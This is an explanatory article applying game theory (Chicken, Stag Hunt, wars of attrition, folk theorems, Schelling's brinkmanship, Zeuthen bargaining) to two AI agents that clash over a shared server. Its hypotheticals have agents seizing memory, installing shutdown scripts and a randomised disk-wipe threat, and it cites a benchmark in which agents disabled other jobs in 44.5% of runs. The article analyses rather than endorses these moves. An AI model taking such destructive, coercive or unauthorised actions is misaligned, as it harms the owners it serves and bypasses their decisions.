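# When to force a breakdown on purpose: the case for and against escalating a bad interaction between agents

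## What does it mean to escalate a bad interaction on purpose?

Escalating a bad interaction on purpose means making it more harmful or more dangerous for both sides, to break a pattern that milder behaviour has failed to change. A union does this when it strikes, a government when it blockades a port, and a flatmate when they stop washing everybody else's dishes. Most of the vocabulary comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and much of the evidence comes from wars and diplomatic crises. The question of whether to escalate now also arises among software agents that work alongside one another on the same machines.

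Suppose a shop and a laboratory rent a server together. Each has put a software agent in charge of its work there. An agent is a program built on an AI model that carries out a task by itself, and these two can change the server's settings. The server has 64 gigabytes of memory. The shop's website needs 40 at busy times, and so does the laboratory's data analysis. One file divides the memory between the two. The shop agent edits the file to give the website 40 gigabytes. An hour later the lab agent finds its analysis running slowly on the remaining 24 and swaps the numbers, and then the shop agent swaps them back. Every edit restarts both programs. By evening the website has gone down a dozen times and the analysis still hasn't finished.

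Nobody here is malicious, and no software is faulty. Both agents are doing what their owners asked. (Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a real counterpart, in which three agents had orders to rewrite one program in three different languages.)

An agent should check that a conflict exists before escalating. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of how AI agents treat other jobs already running on a machine, gives a definition that fits the server well. Two jobs conflict over a limited resource when they need more than the total between them (40 + 40 > 64), or when running them together makes the new job perform below what its task requires. Some resources, such as a lock on a file, can't be meaningfully divided, and jobs conflict over these when their claims can't both be met. Sharing a resource is not enough to count as a conflict.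 The new job has to succeed when the resource is free, fail or fall short while the other job occupies it, and recover once the other job releases it. An agent that skips this test may escalate against another agent because of a bug in its own code.

The conflict is also only partial. The shop and the laboratory both want a working server but disagree about each one's share. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), the aims in the vast majority of real strategic interactions are neither identical nor completely opposed. Escalation makes sense only in these mixed cases. If the aims were identical, there would be nobody to put pressure on. If they were completely opposed, no step could hurt both sides, because whatever one lost the other would gain.

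### Status quo, settlement, breakdown

The status quo is the pattern of behaviour that continues if nobody does anything new. On this server, it is the hourly swapping of the numbers. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. A status quo may or may not be an equilibrium, though people easily confuse the two because a long-running pattern looks stable. The case for escalating depends a good deal on whether the status quo is an equilibrium.

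A settlement is a new arrangement that the agents prefer to the status quo, such as an even split of 32 gigabytes each that neither then tries to change. A breakdown is an outcome in which cooperation or the shared resource fails and every party loses. It can be temporary, like an afternoon's outage, or permanent, like a wiped disk.

Now suppose the lab agent installs a script that switches the whole server off for a day whenever anybody edits the file. This is escalation because the next edit will harm both owners far more than a restart would, whereas swapping the numbers for the thirteenth time would only continue the status quo. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study of military conflict by the research organisation RAND, makes a similar distinction. It counts an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict as escalation only if it crosses a threshold that at least one participant considers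 significant. Because the threshold exists in the participants' minds, one side can cross it without knowing. The study counts such unwitting steps, and plain accidents, as escalation too, but an agent that forces a breakdown on purpose is escalating deliberately.

Seizure is similar to deliberate escalation but distinct from it. An agent might disable the other's program and take the memory, much as agents did in 44.5% of the runs that Xie and colleagues recorded. All the harm then falls on the other side, at least until it notices and responds.

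Software engineers also use "escalate" to mean passing a problem to a person with more authority, which is more clearly called referral. Xie and colleagues expect an ideal agent to try first to finish its own job without touching the other agent. If the two cannot safely run together, it should refer the conflict to the user by explaining it and letting the user decide. Referral takes time but puts nothing at risk that was safe before. On a shared server, the laboratory has no authority over the shop, so the dispute has to reach somebody with authority over both, perhaps the two owners together or the company that runs the machine. Anyone who writes "escalate if blocked" into an agent's instructions should specify which sense they mean.

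### The game of Chicken

The standard game-theory model for this sort of clash is Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other. Whoever swerves loses face, and if neither swerves they crash. Biologists use the same mathematics, which they call hawk–dove, for animals that contest food or territory. On the server, an agent holds if it insists on its 40 gigabytes and gives way if it accepts less. The table shows the two owners' payoffs for one day, with the shop's first.

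| | Lab agent gives way | Lab agent holds |
|---|---|---|
| **Shop agent gives way** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **Shop agent holds** | 5, 1 | −5, −5 |

If both give way, they split the memory and both programs run a little slowly. If only one gives way, the other gets all the memory it needs, and the one that gave way barely runs on what is left. If both hold, they overwrite each other all day and neither program does any useful work. The numbers are invented. Their order makes the game Chicken, but their size also matters when calculating odds.

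An outcome is an equilibrium if neither agent could do better by changing its choice alone. When both give way, each gets 3, but either could get 5 by holding instead, so this is not an equilibrium. When the shop agent holds and the lab agent gives way, the shop agent already has its best result, and the lab agent would drop from 1 to −5 if it also held, so this is an equilibrium. The reverse, where the lab agent holds and the shop agent gives way, is an equilibrium for the same reason. Game theorists call both equilibria pure because neither agent chooses at random.

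The same test shows that the collision, where both agents hold, is not an equilibrium of this game, at least if they play it once. Either agent could raise its payoff from −5 to 1 by giving way while the other holds.

There is one more equilibrium, in which both agents choose at random. Call *p* the probability that the other agent holds. Then:

- holding brings, on average, −5*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 10*p*
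- giving way brings, on average, 1*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − 2*p*

The two are equal when *p* is 0.25. If each agent holds one day in four, at random, neither can do better by changing alone. They then collide on 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25% of days, and each averages 2.5 a day. That is less than the 3 each would get if they always split the memory, but well above the 1 an agent gets if it always gives way to a holder.

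On paper, a worse crash can leave both agents better off in this mixed equilibrium. If the bottom right corner is −50 instead of −5, the balancing probability falls to 2/53, a little under 4%. Collisions drop to about one day in 700, and each side's average rises to roughly 2.92. This is about the strongest support for escalation in the table. But both agents have to know about the change and adjust to it. If they keep holding one day in four out of habit, the average falls to about −0.31.

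The table doesn't determine which agent holds, so that has to depend on some outside fact, such as who arrived first or what happened last time. Among animals, the owner of a territory usually stands its ground and the intruder leaves. The opposite rule would be just as stable mathematically, and a species of spider follows it.

### Two ways to be stuck

The bad status quo can be either of two cells in the table. In one, the lab agent always gives way, collecting 1 a day while the shop collects 5. Herman Kahn, the American nuclear strategist who wrote *On Escalation* (1965), warned that a side desperate to settle without any risk of harm "is likely to get a very bad bargain". This describes the laboratory's position fairly, though a reviewer in The New York Review of Books quoted the line with evident distaste and called the doctrine "global chicken-playing". Always giving way to a holder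 is an equilibrium, so the lab agent can't improve its position by quietly changing its own behaviour.

A settlement is also out of reach as things stand, because the shop gets 5 now and would get only 3 from an even split. Repeating the offer wouldn't change that. Escalation, if it works, takes the 5 away. Once the lab agent holds as well, the shop faces −5, and 3 each is then an improvement for both.

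The other possibility is the standoff in the example, where both agents hold day after day and each gets −5. Either agent could gain 6 tomorrow by giving way, so something outside the one-day table must be keeping them there, for instance the prospect that whoever gives way once will have to give way every day afterwards. Escalation is also harder to make work in a standoff. Both agents are already getting −5 every day, so the step has to bring in something worse, such as the loss of the server itself.

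### What the escalating side is after

The most familiar aim is to win a concession. The lab agent makes trouble so that the shop agent will give way, or at least agree to split the memory. In the excerpts collected by the Hudson Institute, Kahn called this a "competition in risk-taking" in which either side could usually win by raising its effort, provided the other did not cancel the increase by raising its own. Success depends mostly on that condition. In 1917 Germany began sinking merchant ships without restriction, hoping to break the stalemate of the First World War without provoking a matching response. *Dangerous Thresholds* recounts that Britain fought on and the United States entered the war much sooner than Germany had expected. Iraq also failed in 1991, when it fired missiles at Israel to improve its position under sustained air attack. Israel stayed out, and the coalition against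 Iraq refused to be drawn into an early ground war.

The proviso holds when one side has what strategists call escalation dominance, meaning that it can escalate in ways that hurt its opponent and the opponent has no useful way to do the same in return. In the cases the RAND study examined, even much stronger powers rarely achieved this against a committed adversary, and their attempts more often led the adversary to escalate too. Those cases were wars, and no one knows how far the pattern applies to two programs on a server. Still, if both agents have administrator rights, neither has escalation dominance.

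A deliberate escalation can also aim at a reset, which does not require the shop agent to back down. The lab agent might restore the settings file to its factory state and force a full restart, discarding both agents' last edits and making both choose again. The reset succeeds if a different pattern forms afterwards. This requires another round, which the reviewer of Kahn's book remarked that a gamble with nuclear weapons may not allow. There must also be some reason to think the agents will not immediately return to swapping numbers.

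An agent may instead escalate to end the interaction altogether. The lab agent makes the arrangement unworkable so that the owners cancel the contract. This can be sensible if the laboratory has a better alternative, such as a small server of its own that is worth 2 a day after rent, when it would get only 1 a day as the permanent loser. But if the laboratory can simply leave, it should, because that spares everyone the damage. Escalating to get out makes sense only when something blocks a quiet exit, such as a contract that neither owner can cancel while the server still works.

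These aims can be hard to tell apart. If the server stops responding for a day, the shop agent may not know whether it is making a demand, starting over or ending the relationship, and each calls for a different response. *Dangerous Thresholds* distinguishes deliberate escalation that gains an advantage directly from escalation that sends a signal, either to punish past behavior or to warn of something worse. A signal's effect depends on how the other side interprets it. Any settlement depends on the other side too because, as Kahn observed, one party can start a quarrel alone but it usually takes two to make an agreement.

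Escalating on purpose means accepting a likely loss now for a possible gain later. Suppose the laboratory always gives way. If it refuses for one day and the shop agent refuses too, the laboratory gets −5 instead of 1, a loss of 6 points. If the shop then accepts an even split, the laboratory gains 2 points a day and recovers its loss in three days. If the shop holds out for a week first, the laboratory is 42 points down and needs three weeks of even splits to recover. It recovers nothing if the contract runs out on Friday, the shop never gives way, or the disk does not survive the restarts. Whether escalating is better than continuing to give way therefore depends on how likely a settlement is compared with a breakdown. The laboratory can calculate the 6-point loss beforehand, but not the shop agent's reaction. Kahn thought that fear of the other side's reaction, or overreaction, most often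 deterred people from escalating, more than the harm from the step itself.

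## Why do agents stay in a pattern that harms all of them?

The laboratory has to know what keeps the present pattern going to guess how the shop agent will react to a refusal. Bad patterns last for different reasons, and a step that breaks one can make another worse. Game theory offers at least five explanations. In some, the pattern is an equilibrium, while in others an agent could gain by leaving it tomorrow but has some reason not to.

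### Coordination failure

In 1755 the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau described hunters who can bring down a stag only if every one of them stays at his post. A hunter who leaves to chase a rabbit gets a small meal and spoils the hunt for the rest. Game theorists call this the Stag Hunt. *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) gives a version with two levels of effort. Each hunter's share of the catch is twice the lowest effort in the group, and each unit of effort subtracts 1 from the payoff of whoever makes it. If all choose effort 2, each gets 4 − 2 = 2. If all choose effort 1, each gets 2 − 1 = 1. Anyone who chooses 2 while someone else chooses 1 gets 2 − 2 = 0.

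The game has two equilibria, one with every hunter at 2 and one with every hunter at 1. No hunter benefits from the group being at 1, and they all already know that 2 is better. They stay at 1 because a hunter who switches alone loses a point and achieves nothing.

In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) had groups of 14 to 16 students choose an effort from 1 to 7 in repeated rounds, without talking. Each round, a student earned 60 cents plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort. Each student therefore earned $1.30 if everybody chose 7 and $0.70 if everybody chose 1, but a student who chose 7 when anyone else chose 1 earned only 10 cents. According to Crawford, the first choices varied widely. Efforts then fell, and within ten rounds 72% of the students had reached effort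 1.

Suppose a student is choosing only between 7 and 1, and thinks the others are too. Choosing 7 pays better on average if the chance that everybody else also chooses 7 is above one half. That requires more than 50% confidence in a single partner, but more than 95% confidence in each of 15 others deciding independently. The students behaved much as this suggests. When the experimenters put them in fixed pairs with the same payoffs, 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds.

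The experimenters also tried something close to a reset. Partway through some sessions they made effort free, and by the fifth round 96% of the students were choosing effort 7. Then they brought the cost back. Within five rounds 84% of the students were at effort 1, even though they had just seen that they could all do better. This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a shake-up will fix a group by itself.

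Still, large groups of strangers who can't talk to each other are a hard case. Devetag and Ortmann (2006), in *When and Why?*, surveyed the later experiments and concluded that coordination failure is probably the exception, in the laboratory and outside it. Other researchers did reproduce the slide into coordination failure, with as few as six players. But groups did better when the efficient outcome paid more, or when they played more rounds with less money at stake in each. In one two-player Stag Hunt, the risky choice paid 1,000 if both players made it and nothing otherwise, while the safe choice always paid 800. Players often got stuck on the safe choice when they couldn't talk, and still did when only one of them could, but letting both talk solved the problem.

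Whether escalation can get the group out of this trap depends on which choice it makes less attractive. If a hunter threatens the others, they have one more reason to doubt that everyone will turn up for the stag. Driving off all the rabbits also makes the group worse off for the moment, but it removes the reward for the safe choice. In Crawford's version, taking one point away from effort 1 reduces its payoff to 0, the least that effort 2 can yield, so nobody has anything to lose by trying for the stag.

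Targeted harm of this kind has some experimental support. In *Punishing the weakest link*, Le Lec, Matthey and Rydval let players sanction one another after each round of a minimum-effort game. Most groups had already settled on a poor outcome, and effort rose substantially once sanctions were available. An earlier version of the paper compared this with free communication after each round, which helped only temporarily. The economist Riedl reports experiments in which players could choose whom to interact with. Players who made high efforts excluded those who didn't, the excluded players learned to do better, and welfare was 40 to 60% higher than when players had no such choice. In both designs, players could aim the harm at whoever was holding the group back. Harm that falls equally on everyone, whatever their effort, doesn't change the incentive to choose one level of effort over another.

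### A retaliation loop

Suppose the shop and the laboratory each run a heavy backup once a day. Each prefers to run its own in the daytime, but that badly slows the other's work. Each side gets 3 points on a day when both wait for night and 1 when neither waits. If only one runs its backup in the daytime, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting (running in the daytime) whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate (waiting for night) than if both defect.

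Suppose both agents now follow tit-for-tat, a rule that says to cooperate on the first day and then do whatever the other agent did the day before. They cooperate for months. Then a clock error starts the shop's backup at noon. The next day the lab agent copies that defection, while the shop agent copies the lab agent's cooperation and waits for night. The day after, they swap roles. From then on each gets 5 and 0 on alternate days, averaging 2.5 instead of 3.

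Another slip may restore cooperation, or it may leave both agents defecting, and they will then keep copying each other's defection for 1 point a day each. If slips are independent and equally likely in either direction, the pair spends a quarter of its days, in the long run, in each of the four combinations of moves. Each agent then averages (3 + 5 + 0 + 1) ÷ 4 = 2.25 points a day, the same as if both chose their moves by tossing coins. Making slips rarer slows the drift toward this average but doesn't change it.

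Yet either agent could end the alternation alone by letting an offence pass when its turn to retaliate comes. It would then get 3 points instead of 5 that day and 3 instead of 0 the next, for a two-day total of 6 instead of 5. So the loop isn't an equilibrium for agents that care about the next day's points as well. They stay in it because tit-for-tat responds only to the previous day's move, and each retaliation follows a real offence.

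Escalation makes this trap worse. If the lab agent defects on a day when its rule tells it to cooperate, hoping to deter the shop from defecting, both agents defect that day and keep defecting, and their average payoff drops from 2.5 to 1. A harsher rule does no better. Under grim trigger, an agent cooperates until the other first defects and then defects forever, so one clock error would permanently end cooperation. More forgiving rules can recover from such errors.

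### A war of attrition

The economist Martin Shubik described the best-known example in 1971. An auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder must also pay their bid and gets nothing. Two people, Ana and Ben, outbid each other by five cents at a time. Eventually Ana has bid $2.00 for the dollar and Ben $2.05.

If Ana stops, she loses $2.00. If she bids $2.10 and Ben stops, she wins the dollar and loses $1.10 overall. If Ben bids again and she then stops, she loses $2.10. She is risking 10 cents to save 90, so another bid pays on average if she thinks Ben is more than 10% likely to stop. This calculation leaves out the money she has already committed, so she isn't simply falling for the sunk cost fallacy. Ben faces the same choice on his next turn, and the choice would be the same if the bids had reached $20.

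This is a war of attrition, a contest in which continuing harms both sides and the first to give in loses. The standoff on the server is one too if each agent holds out because the other may give in tomorrow.

Theorists disagree about whether bidders like Ana are rational. Shubik called the result a paradox, and several later writers called the bidders irrational. They usually assume a limit on what each bidder can spend and reason backwards from the last affordable bid. They then look for a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies that would still be an equilibrium if play began from any later point. They conclude that nobody should open the bidding.

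Lescanne and Perrinel (2018), in *On the Rationality of Escalation*, reject that argument because it changes the game. They prove that without a spending limit, it is not an equilibrium for both bidders always to stop. If Ben is certain to stop, Ana can bid five cents and win the dollar. They find two equilibria, and in each, one bidder always continues while the other always stops. It is therefore rational for a bidder to bid if they expect the other to stop. Lescanne and Perrinel had at first believed the opposite, but changed their minds when they failed to prove it with Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

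Lescanne (2011), in *Rationality and Escalation in Infinite Extensive Games*, attributes the result to an assumption of infinite resources. Lescanne argues that adding a maximum bid changes the answer completely, whereas Shubik had left one out because he thought it would produce nothing of general interest.

The proof looks sound but proves less than its title suggests. In both equilibria one side stops at once, so the price never climbs. It climbs only when Ana and Ben each expect the other to stop and at least one of them is wrong. By the fortieth bid, both have had plenty of evidence that someone is wrong. Real bidders also run out of money, though a software agent with no spending limit in its instructions could well reason as if its money would never run out.

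Ordinary escalation doesn't end the auction, since every new bid is already an escalation, but a big jump can. If Ana jumps from $2.00 to $3.00, Ben would have to bid $3.05 to win the dollar. He would then lose $2.05, the same as if he stopped now, so he has no reason to bid. But Ana has paid $3.00 for a dollar and lost $2.00, the same as if she had quit. Any jump large enough to remove Ben's incentive to continue leaves her no better off than quitting. With a smaller jump, she is betting that Ben will stop even though he could still reduce his loss by outbidding her. Either bidder can quit without the other's agreement, and loses less the earlier they do it.

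### A pattern that punishment keeps in place

Agents can also keep a pattern going by punishing anyone who departs from it, even when the departure would help them. *Hell is game theory folk theorems*, a 2023 LessWrong dialogue by jessicata, describes an extreme case. A hundred prisoners each have a dial that runs from 30 to 100, and the average of the dials sets the temperature, in degrees Celsius, for everyone. A new round starts every ten seconds. The heat does the prisoners no lasting damage, but they all hate it, and they all set their dials to 99.

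They do so because of a rule that everybody follows. If anyone sets a dial below the going temperature, everyone sets 100 in the next round, and then they return to 99. Refusing to join in the punishment counts as a fresh offence. The payoffs are easy to work out:

- An agent that sets 30 for a single round lowers the average by 69 ÷ 100 = 0.69 degrees. In the next round everybody suffers 100 instead of 99. It has gained 0.69 once and then lost 1.
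- An agent that stays at 30 forever faces 99 dials at 100. The average is (30 + 9,900) ÷ 100 = 99.3, so after the first round it loses 0.3 a round.
- If all the agents moved to 30, each would gain 69 degrees a round.

The pattern is therefore an equilibrium. The general result behind this is the folk theorem, which applies to games that very patient players repeat forever. Roughly, an equilibrium can produce any average payoff that the game can generate and that gives each player more than it could secure if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the dial game, the worst that 99 others can inflict on an agent is 99.3 degrees. An equilibrium can therefore hold the temperature at 99, which is slightly better, or at any lower temperature down to 30.

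The theorem establishes which patterns can last, but not which ones will arise. For that reason, many readers on the forum found the example absurd and couldn't see why anybody would punish a person for cooling the room. One answer is that the rule may once have been useful. A commenter on *Explaining “Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems”*, a follow-up post that sets out the mathematics more plainly, imagined a place that used to be freezing, where people had good reason to insist on high settings and never managed to discuss them again after it warmed up. Another commenter there simulated agents that drifted towards whichever strategy had been working best, and in all ten runs every agent ended up at 30. Those agents began with random strategies, so the runs are evidence about how likely a group is to fall into the trap, but they provide little evidence about how a group already in it gets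 out.

Of the five traps, this is the one where deliberate escalation is most likely to work. An agent that fixes its dial at 30 and ignores the punishment makes life slightly worse for everybody, itself included. But the others are now already at 100, and the rule contains no harsher punishment. *Milder temperature makes a hell stable*, another post on the same forum, points out that each of them can therefore turn its own dial down to 30 and lower the temperature by 0.7 degrees without extra penalty. If even one does, the average is 98.6, with two agents at 30 and 98 at 100, which is better than the status quo.

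The loss from holding out is also small. Over 230 rounds, which take a little over half an hour at ten seconds each, it totals about 69 degree-rounds. A single round at 30 degrees would make up for that.

Whether the others should keep punishing depends on how long they expect the holdout to last. If they expect it to give in next round, each should keep punishing, because turning down its dial gains 0.7 now but brings back a punishment that loses 1. If they expect it to stay at 30 for good, the punishment will come whatever they do, so each should turn down its dial to gain the 0.7. An agent that holds out without making clear that it will continue may suffer 99.3 degrees for a long time without changing what the others do.

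Better-designed punishments are also harder to exhaust. *Milder temperature* proposes a rule that starts from a cooler setting and adds one degree for each agent that disobeys, up to 100. If the rule starts at 89, for example, a lone holdout at 30 raises the average to 89.4, and the punishment can keep increasing until eleven agents have disobeyed. It takes sixteen agents, all staying at 30, to bring the temperature below 89 while the rest punish at full strength. The problem is then again to get enough agents to move together, much as in the Stag Hunt.

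### Always giving way

When the lab agent always gives way in Chicken, the pattern doesn't harm everyone, since the shop gets its best possible outcome. But the lab agent is as stuck as any of the prisoners. Over a single day, it does better by holding only if the shop agent is more than 75% likely to give way. That looks less likely each day the lab agent gives way, because the shop agent has one more day's evidence that holding works.

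Escalation can free the agents from this trap because when the laboratory refuses to yield, the shop loses its advantage and an even split becomes attractive to it. But once both agents refuse to yield, the laboratory would also do better to give way. If each waits for the other to do so, the unfair arrangement is replaced by a war of attrition.

### When does toughness pay?

A threat makes some opponents back down and provokes others. Economists call actions strategic complements if aggression by one side makes aggression more attractive to the other, and strategic substitutes if it makes aggression less attractive. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2017) treats the Stag Hunt as the standard game of complements and Chicken as the standard game of substitutes.

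In one model, two players each control part of a disputed territory, and each can leave the boundary alone or make an irrevocable claim to more. If only one makes a claim, the other may concede or fight, and if both do, they fight. When the losses from fighting are very large, the actions are substitutes, meaning each player is less inclined to make a claim if it expects the other to. When those losses are small and whoever moves first has a large advantage, the actions are complements, and expecting a claim makes each player more inclined to make one. This is because players mind losing land more than they value gaining the same amount, so the fear of being caught unprepared outweighs the temptation to take more.

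In games with strategic complements, conflict comes from distrust. Each side attacks because it expects an attack, so a threat confirms the fear behind the conflict. In earlier models of such games, Baliga and Sjöström found that talk between the sides could restore trust, and that a hostile third party could start a fight by sending alarming messages. The retaliation loop is similar, because a tit-for-tat player answers every defection with another.

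With substitutes, conflict comes from failed deterrence: one side grabs because it expects the other to let it. Khrushchev apparently backed the Cuban revolution in 1960 because he was convinced that the United States would not risk a major war over the island. Toughness can help here, since an agent that expects resistance has less reason to grab. Similarly, a bidder in the dollar auction who was sure the other would never stop ought to stop at once. The dials don't fit either description well. A lone holdout succeeds there by exhausting a punishment, and the others follow because they wanted a cooler room all along.

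An agent considering a threat can ask what the other agent would do if it were certain of facing aggression. The threat will probably make things worse if the other agent would fight back, but it may work if that agent would give way. The answer can differ between the two sides. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a player who holds much more of the territory than its rival always meets aggression with aggression, because it has so much to lose. A laboratory that has been giving way for months should therefore not assume that a shop used to having 40 gigabytes will retreat.

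Making a collision more harmful can also backfire. In the model, when the harm from fighting rises from a low level, each side will concede more to avoid a fight, which makes grabbing more tempting and leads to more conflict. A further increase discourages challenges only when the harm is already very high. A script that shuts the server down for a day could therefore encourage the edits it was meant to prevent.

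In both sorts of game, a player can usefully toughen its position by reducing what it would lose in a fight. It will then concede less, so its opponent has less to gain from a challenge and becomes less aggressive. If the laboratory saves a copy of its analysis every hour, it loses very little in a crash and can refuse a bad split without threatening anybody. These results come from an idealised model in which the players know almost everything about each other, but this precaution does little harm if the model is wrong.

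| Trap | What sustains it | What escalation does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination failure | Doubt that all the others will make the effort | General threats add to the doubt; a penalty aimed at low effort can raise everyone's effort |
| Retaliation loop | Each side copies the other's last punishment | Makes it worse by supplying another punishment to copy |
| War of attrition | One more step is cheap, and the other side may quit | Prolongs it, or ends it at the cost of the whole prize |
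| Pattern kept in place by punishment | Any agent that departs alone ends up worse off | Can exhaust the punishment cheaply, if the others believe the holdout will last; a graduated punishment takes several agents |
| Always giving way in Chicken | Refusing costs more than conceding while the other side holds | Can win a better split if the other side retreats; otherwise starts a war of attrition |

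## How does a shared risk of disaster make the other side give way?

Suppose the laboratory gets 1 point a day while the shop gets 5, and the lab wants more. Its agent threatens to wipe the server's disk unless the shop agent splits the memory evenly by noon. The shop agent has good reason to ignore the threat. If noon passes and nothing has changed, the lab agent can wipe the disk, destroying its own analysis along with the shop's website, or it can do nothing and keep getting 1 point a day. It will prefer to do nothing, and the shop agent can predict this before noon.

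A threat to ruin both sides is hard to believe if the threatener can still choose whether to carry it out. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), given as a lecture in 1959, describes this problem as a small game in which the victim can resist or comply and the threatener can punish or accept. Punishing usually hurts the threatener too, so the victim doubts that it will happen. Ellsberg listed four ways to make the threat more plausible. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, stake something that it would lose by backing down, make the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear to be irrational.

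Another solution is for the threatener not to make the final decision at all, and to leave it partly to chance.

### A threat that leaves something to chance

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling describes two people in a rowing boat. If one threatens to capsize it unless the other rows, the other won't believe him. But if he starts rocking the boat, it may tip over whether he wants it to or not. The other person can end the danger by rowing, and has a reason to do so even without believing that anyone would capsize the boat on purpose.

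Brinkmanship means creating a shared risk of disaster that neither side fully controls, to make the other side give way. Schelling compared the brink to a curved slope that gets steeper towards a chasm. Two climbers roped together on it can't tell exactly how likely they are to slip, and either one may drag the other down despite trying not to. Schelling thought people misunderstood the word "brinkmanship" because they imagined the edge of a cliff, where a climber can stand firmly and decide whether to jump.

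The lab agent could install a script on the server that has a 5% chance of wiping the disk every hour until the file shows an even split. The agent would then never have to decide to wipe the disk. Schelling imagined a similar device, a box with a roulette wheel that might start a total war on any day until the opponent complied, and that its owner could not stop.

The danger starts as soon as the script does, so the size of the risk matters. An ordinary threat does no harm if it works, even if it is far too big, because nobody carries it out. But if the shop agent takes two hours to read the message and edit the file, the 5% script will wipe the disk about 10% of the time, even if the shop agent is willing to comply. A 50% script would wipe it 75% of the time. Schelling's example is a driver who speeds up to make an armed hitchhiker throw his gun out of the window. The driver has to choose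 a speed he can survive until the hitchhiker obeys.

Someone who makes a threat to prevent an action can wait after making it. But the laboratory wants the shop to give up memory it already has, and Schelling observed that someone who uses a threat to make the other side act often has to begin the punishment and continue it until they do.

States don't need a randomizing device to create a shared risk, because crises already produce false alarms, misunderstood orders and officers who act without permission. Schelling argued that a small war frightens a great power partly because nobody can be sure it will stay small. Agents can also create a shared risk without intending to. If each restart has a slight chance of corrupting the disk, two agents that swap the numbers all day, restarting each time, already share a risk of losing it.

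The uncertainty has to come from events that the lab agent can't control. If the lab agent is only vague about its intentions, announcing that it may or may not wipe the disk at noon, the choice is still its own, and the shop agent can still predict that it won't.

Surviving a risk for a while is also weak evidence that the risk is small. Schelling pointed out that a person who survives one round of Russian roulette shouldn't conclude that the game is safe. A script with a 5% chance of wiping the disk each hour would still leave it intact after ten hours about 60% of the time.

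### How much risk is enough?

Suppose the shop agent is deciding whether to go on holding against a lab agent that is also holding. If it gives way, it gets 1. If it holds, there is a probability *r* of breakdown, which is worth −5 to it. Otherwise the lab agent gives way and the shop gets 5. Holding therefore brings, on average:

5(1 − *r*) − 5*r* = 5 − 10*r*

This is more than 1 as long as *r* is below 0.4. That limit is the shop agent's critical risk, the highest probability of breakdown it will accept rather than give way. In general:

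critical risk = (win − concede) ÷ (win − breakdown)

Here the limit is (5 − 1) ÷ (5 + 5) = 0.4, or 40%. The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen devised this comparison for wage disputes, the game theorist John Harsanyi developed it, and Ellsberg applied it to threats. The limit is higher than the 25% that balanced the one-day game of Chicken because the other agent is already holding, so giving way always brings 1 and never 3.

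The laboratory can make the shop agent give way by raising the danger above this limit or by lowering the limit. If the laboratory asks only for an even split, conceding is worth 3 to the shop, and the limit falls to (5 − 3) ÷ 10 = 20%, half the limit for the original demand. A more harmful breakdown also lowers the limit. If the breakdown is worth −50 to the shop, the limit for the original demand is about 7%. An agent that keeps good backups has a higher limit, because a breakdown harms it less.

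Schelling derived the same threshold from the threatener's side. If complying is worth 0 to the victim, successful defiance 1 and disaster −*X*, the threatened probability of disaster has to exceed 1 ÷ (1 + *X*). For the demand for an even split, *X* is 4, so the threshold is again 0.2.

He also showed why the threatener shouldn't threaten much more risk than it needs to. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the shop agent won't respond to any threat, perhaps because it never reads the message. If the laboratory commits itself to certain disaster if the shop agent doesn't give way, it gets 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × (−5) = 0.6 on average, which is worse than the 1 it gets now. If it threatens a risk just above 20% instead, a failed threat usually leaves it with the same 1 point, and it gets about 2.04 on average, which is better than not threatening at all.

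This calculation assumes that the chance of failure is the same at every level of risk. Schelling compared it to a world with two sorts of burglar, those who steal for money and can be deterred by a sufficient risk of arrest, and those who steal for fun and can't be deterred at all. If opponents vary gradually in toughness, a larger risk will persuade more of them, and the best threat may be well above the minimum.

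### A bargaining rule for software

Two agents can also compare their critical risks without putting anything in danger. Rosenschein and Zlotkin (1994) turned this comparison into a bargaining rule in *Rules of Encounter*, a book on negotiation among computers. In *Bilateral Negotiation*, Endriss (2006) credits them with naming the rule's two parts, though the basic ideas went back to the 1950s.

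In the first part, the Monotonic Concession Protocol, the agents make proposals in rounds. Each round, an agent can repeat its last proposal or offer the other agent something better, but it can't withdraw a concession. If neither concedes, the talks fail. The second part, the Zeuthen strategy, determines who concedes. The agent with the lower critical risk has more to lose from failure, so it improves its offer just enough that the other agent then has the lower critical risk.

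The lecture notes *Spieltheorie in Multiagentensystemen* give the formula for talks whose failure is worth nothing to either side. An agent takes the value to itself of its own proposal, subtracts the value to itself of the other's, and divides the result by the value of its own. If failure is worth something to an agent, the agent first subtracts that amount from the divisor.

Suppose the shop and the laboratory are dividing ten hours of exclusive server time. If they fail to agree, the shop gets nothing, but the laboratory can use an old machine that does four hours' worth of work.

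| Round | Shop proposes (shop, lab) | Lab proposes (shop, lab) | Shop's critical risk | Lab's critical risk | Who concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 5 | 2, 8 | (5 − 2) ÷ 5 = 0.60 | (8 − 5) ÷ (8 − 4) = 0.75 | Shop |
| 2 | 3, 7 | 2, 8 | (3 − 2) ÷ 3 = 0.33 | (8 − 7) ÷ (8 − 4) = 0.25 | Lab |
| 3 | 3, 7 | 3, 7 | – | – | Agreement |

The shop agent goes straight from 5 hours to 3 because at 4 the two critical risks would be equal. The laboratory ends up with seven of the ten hours because it has the old machine to fall back on. *A Negotiator's Backup Plan* (Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag, 2024) presents a strategy for software negotiators based on the same idea, that an agent with a good fallback can risk failure and aim for a better deal.

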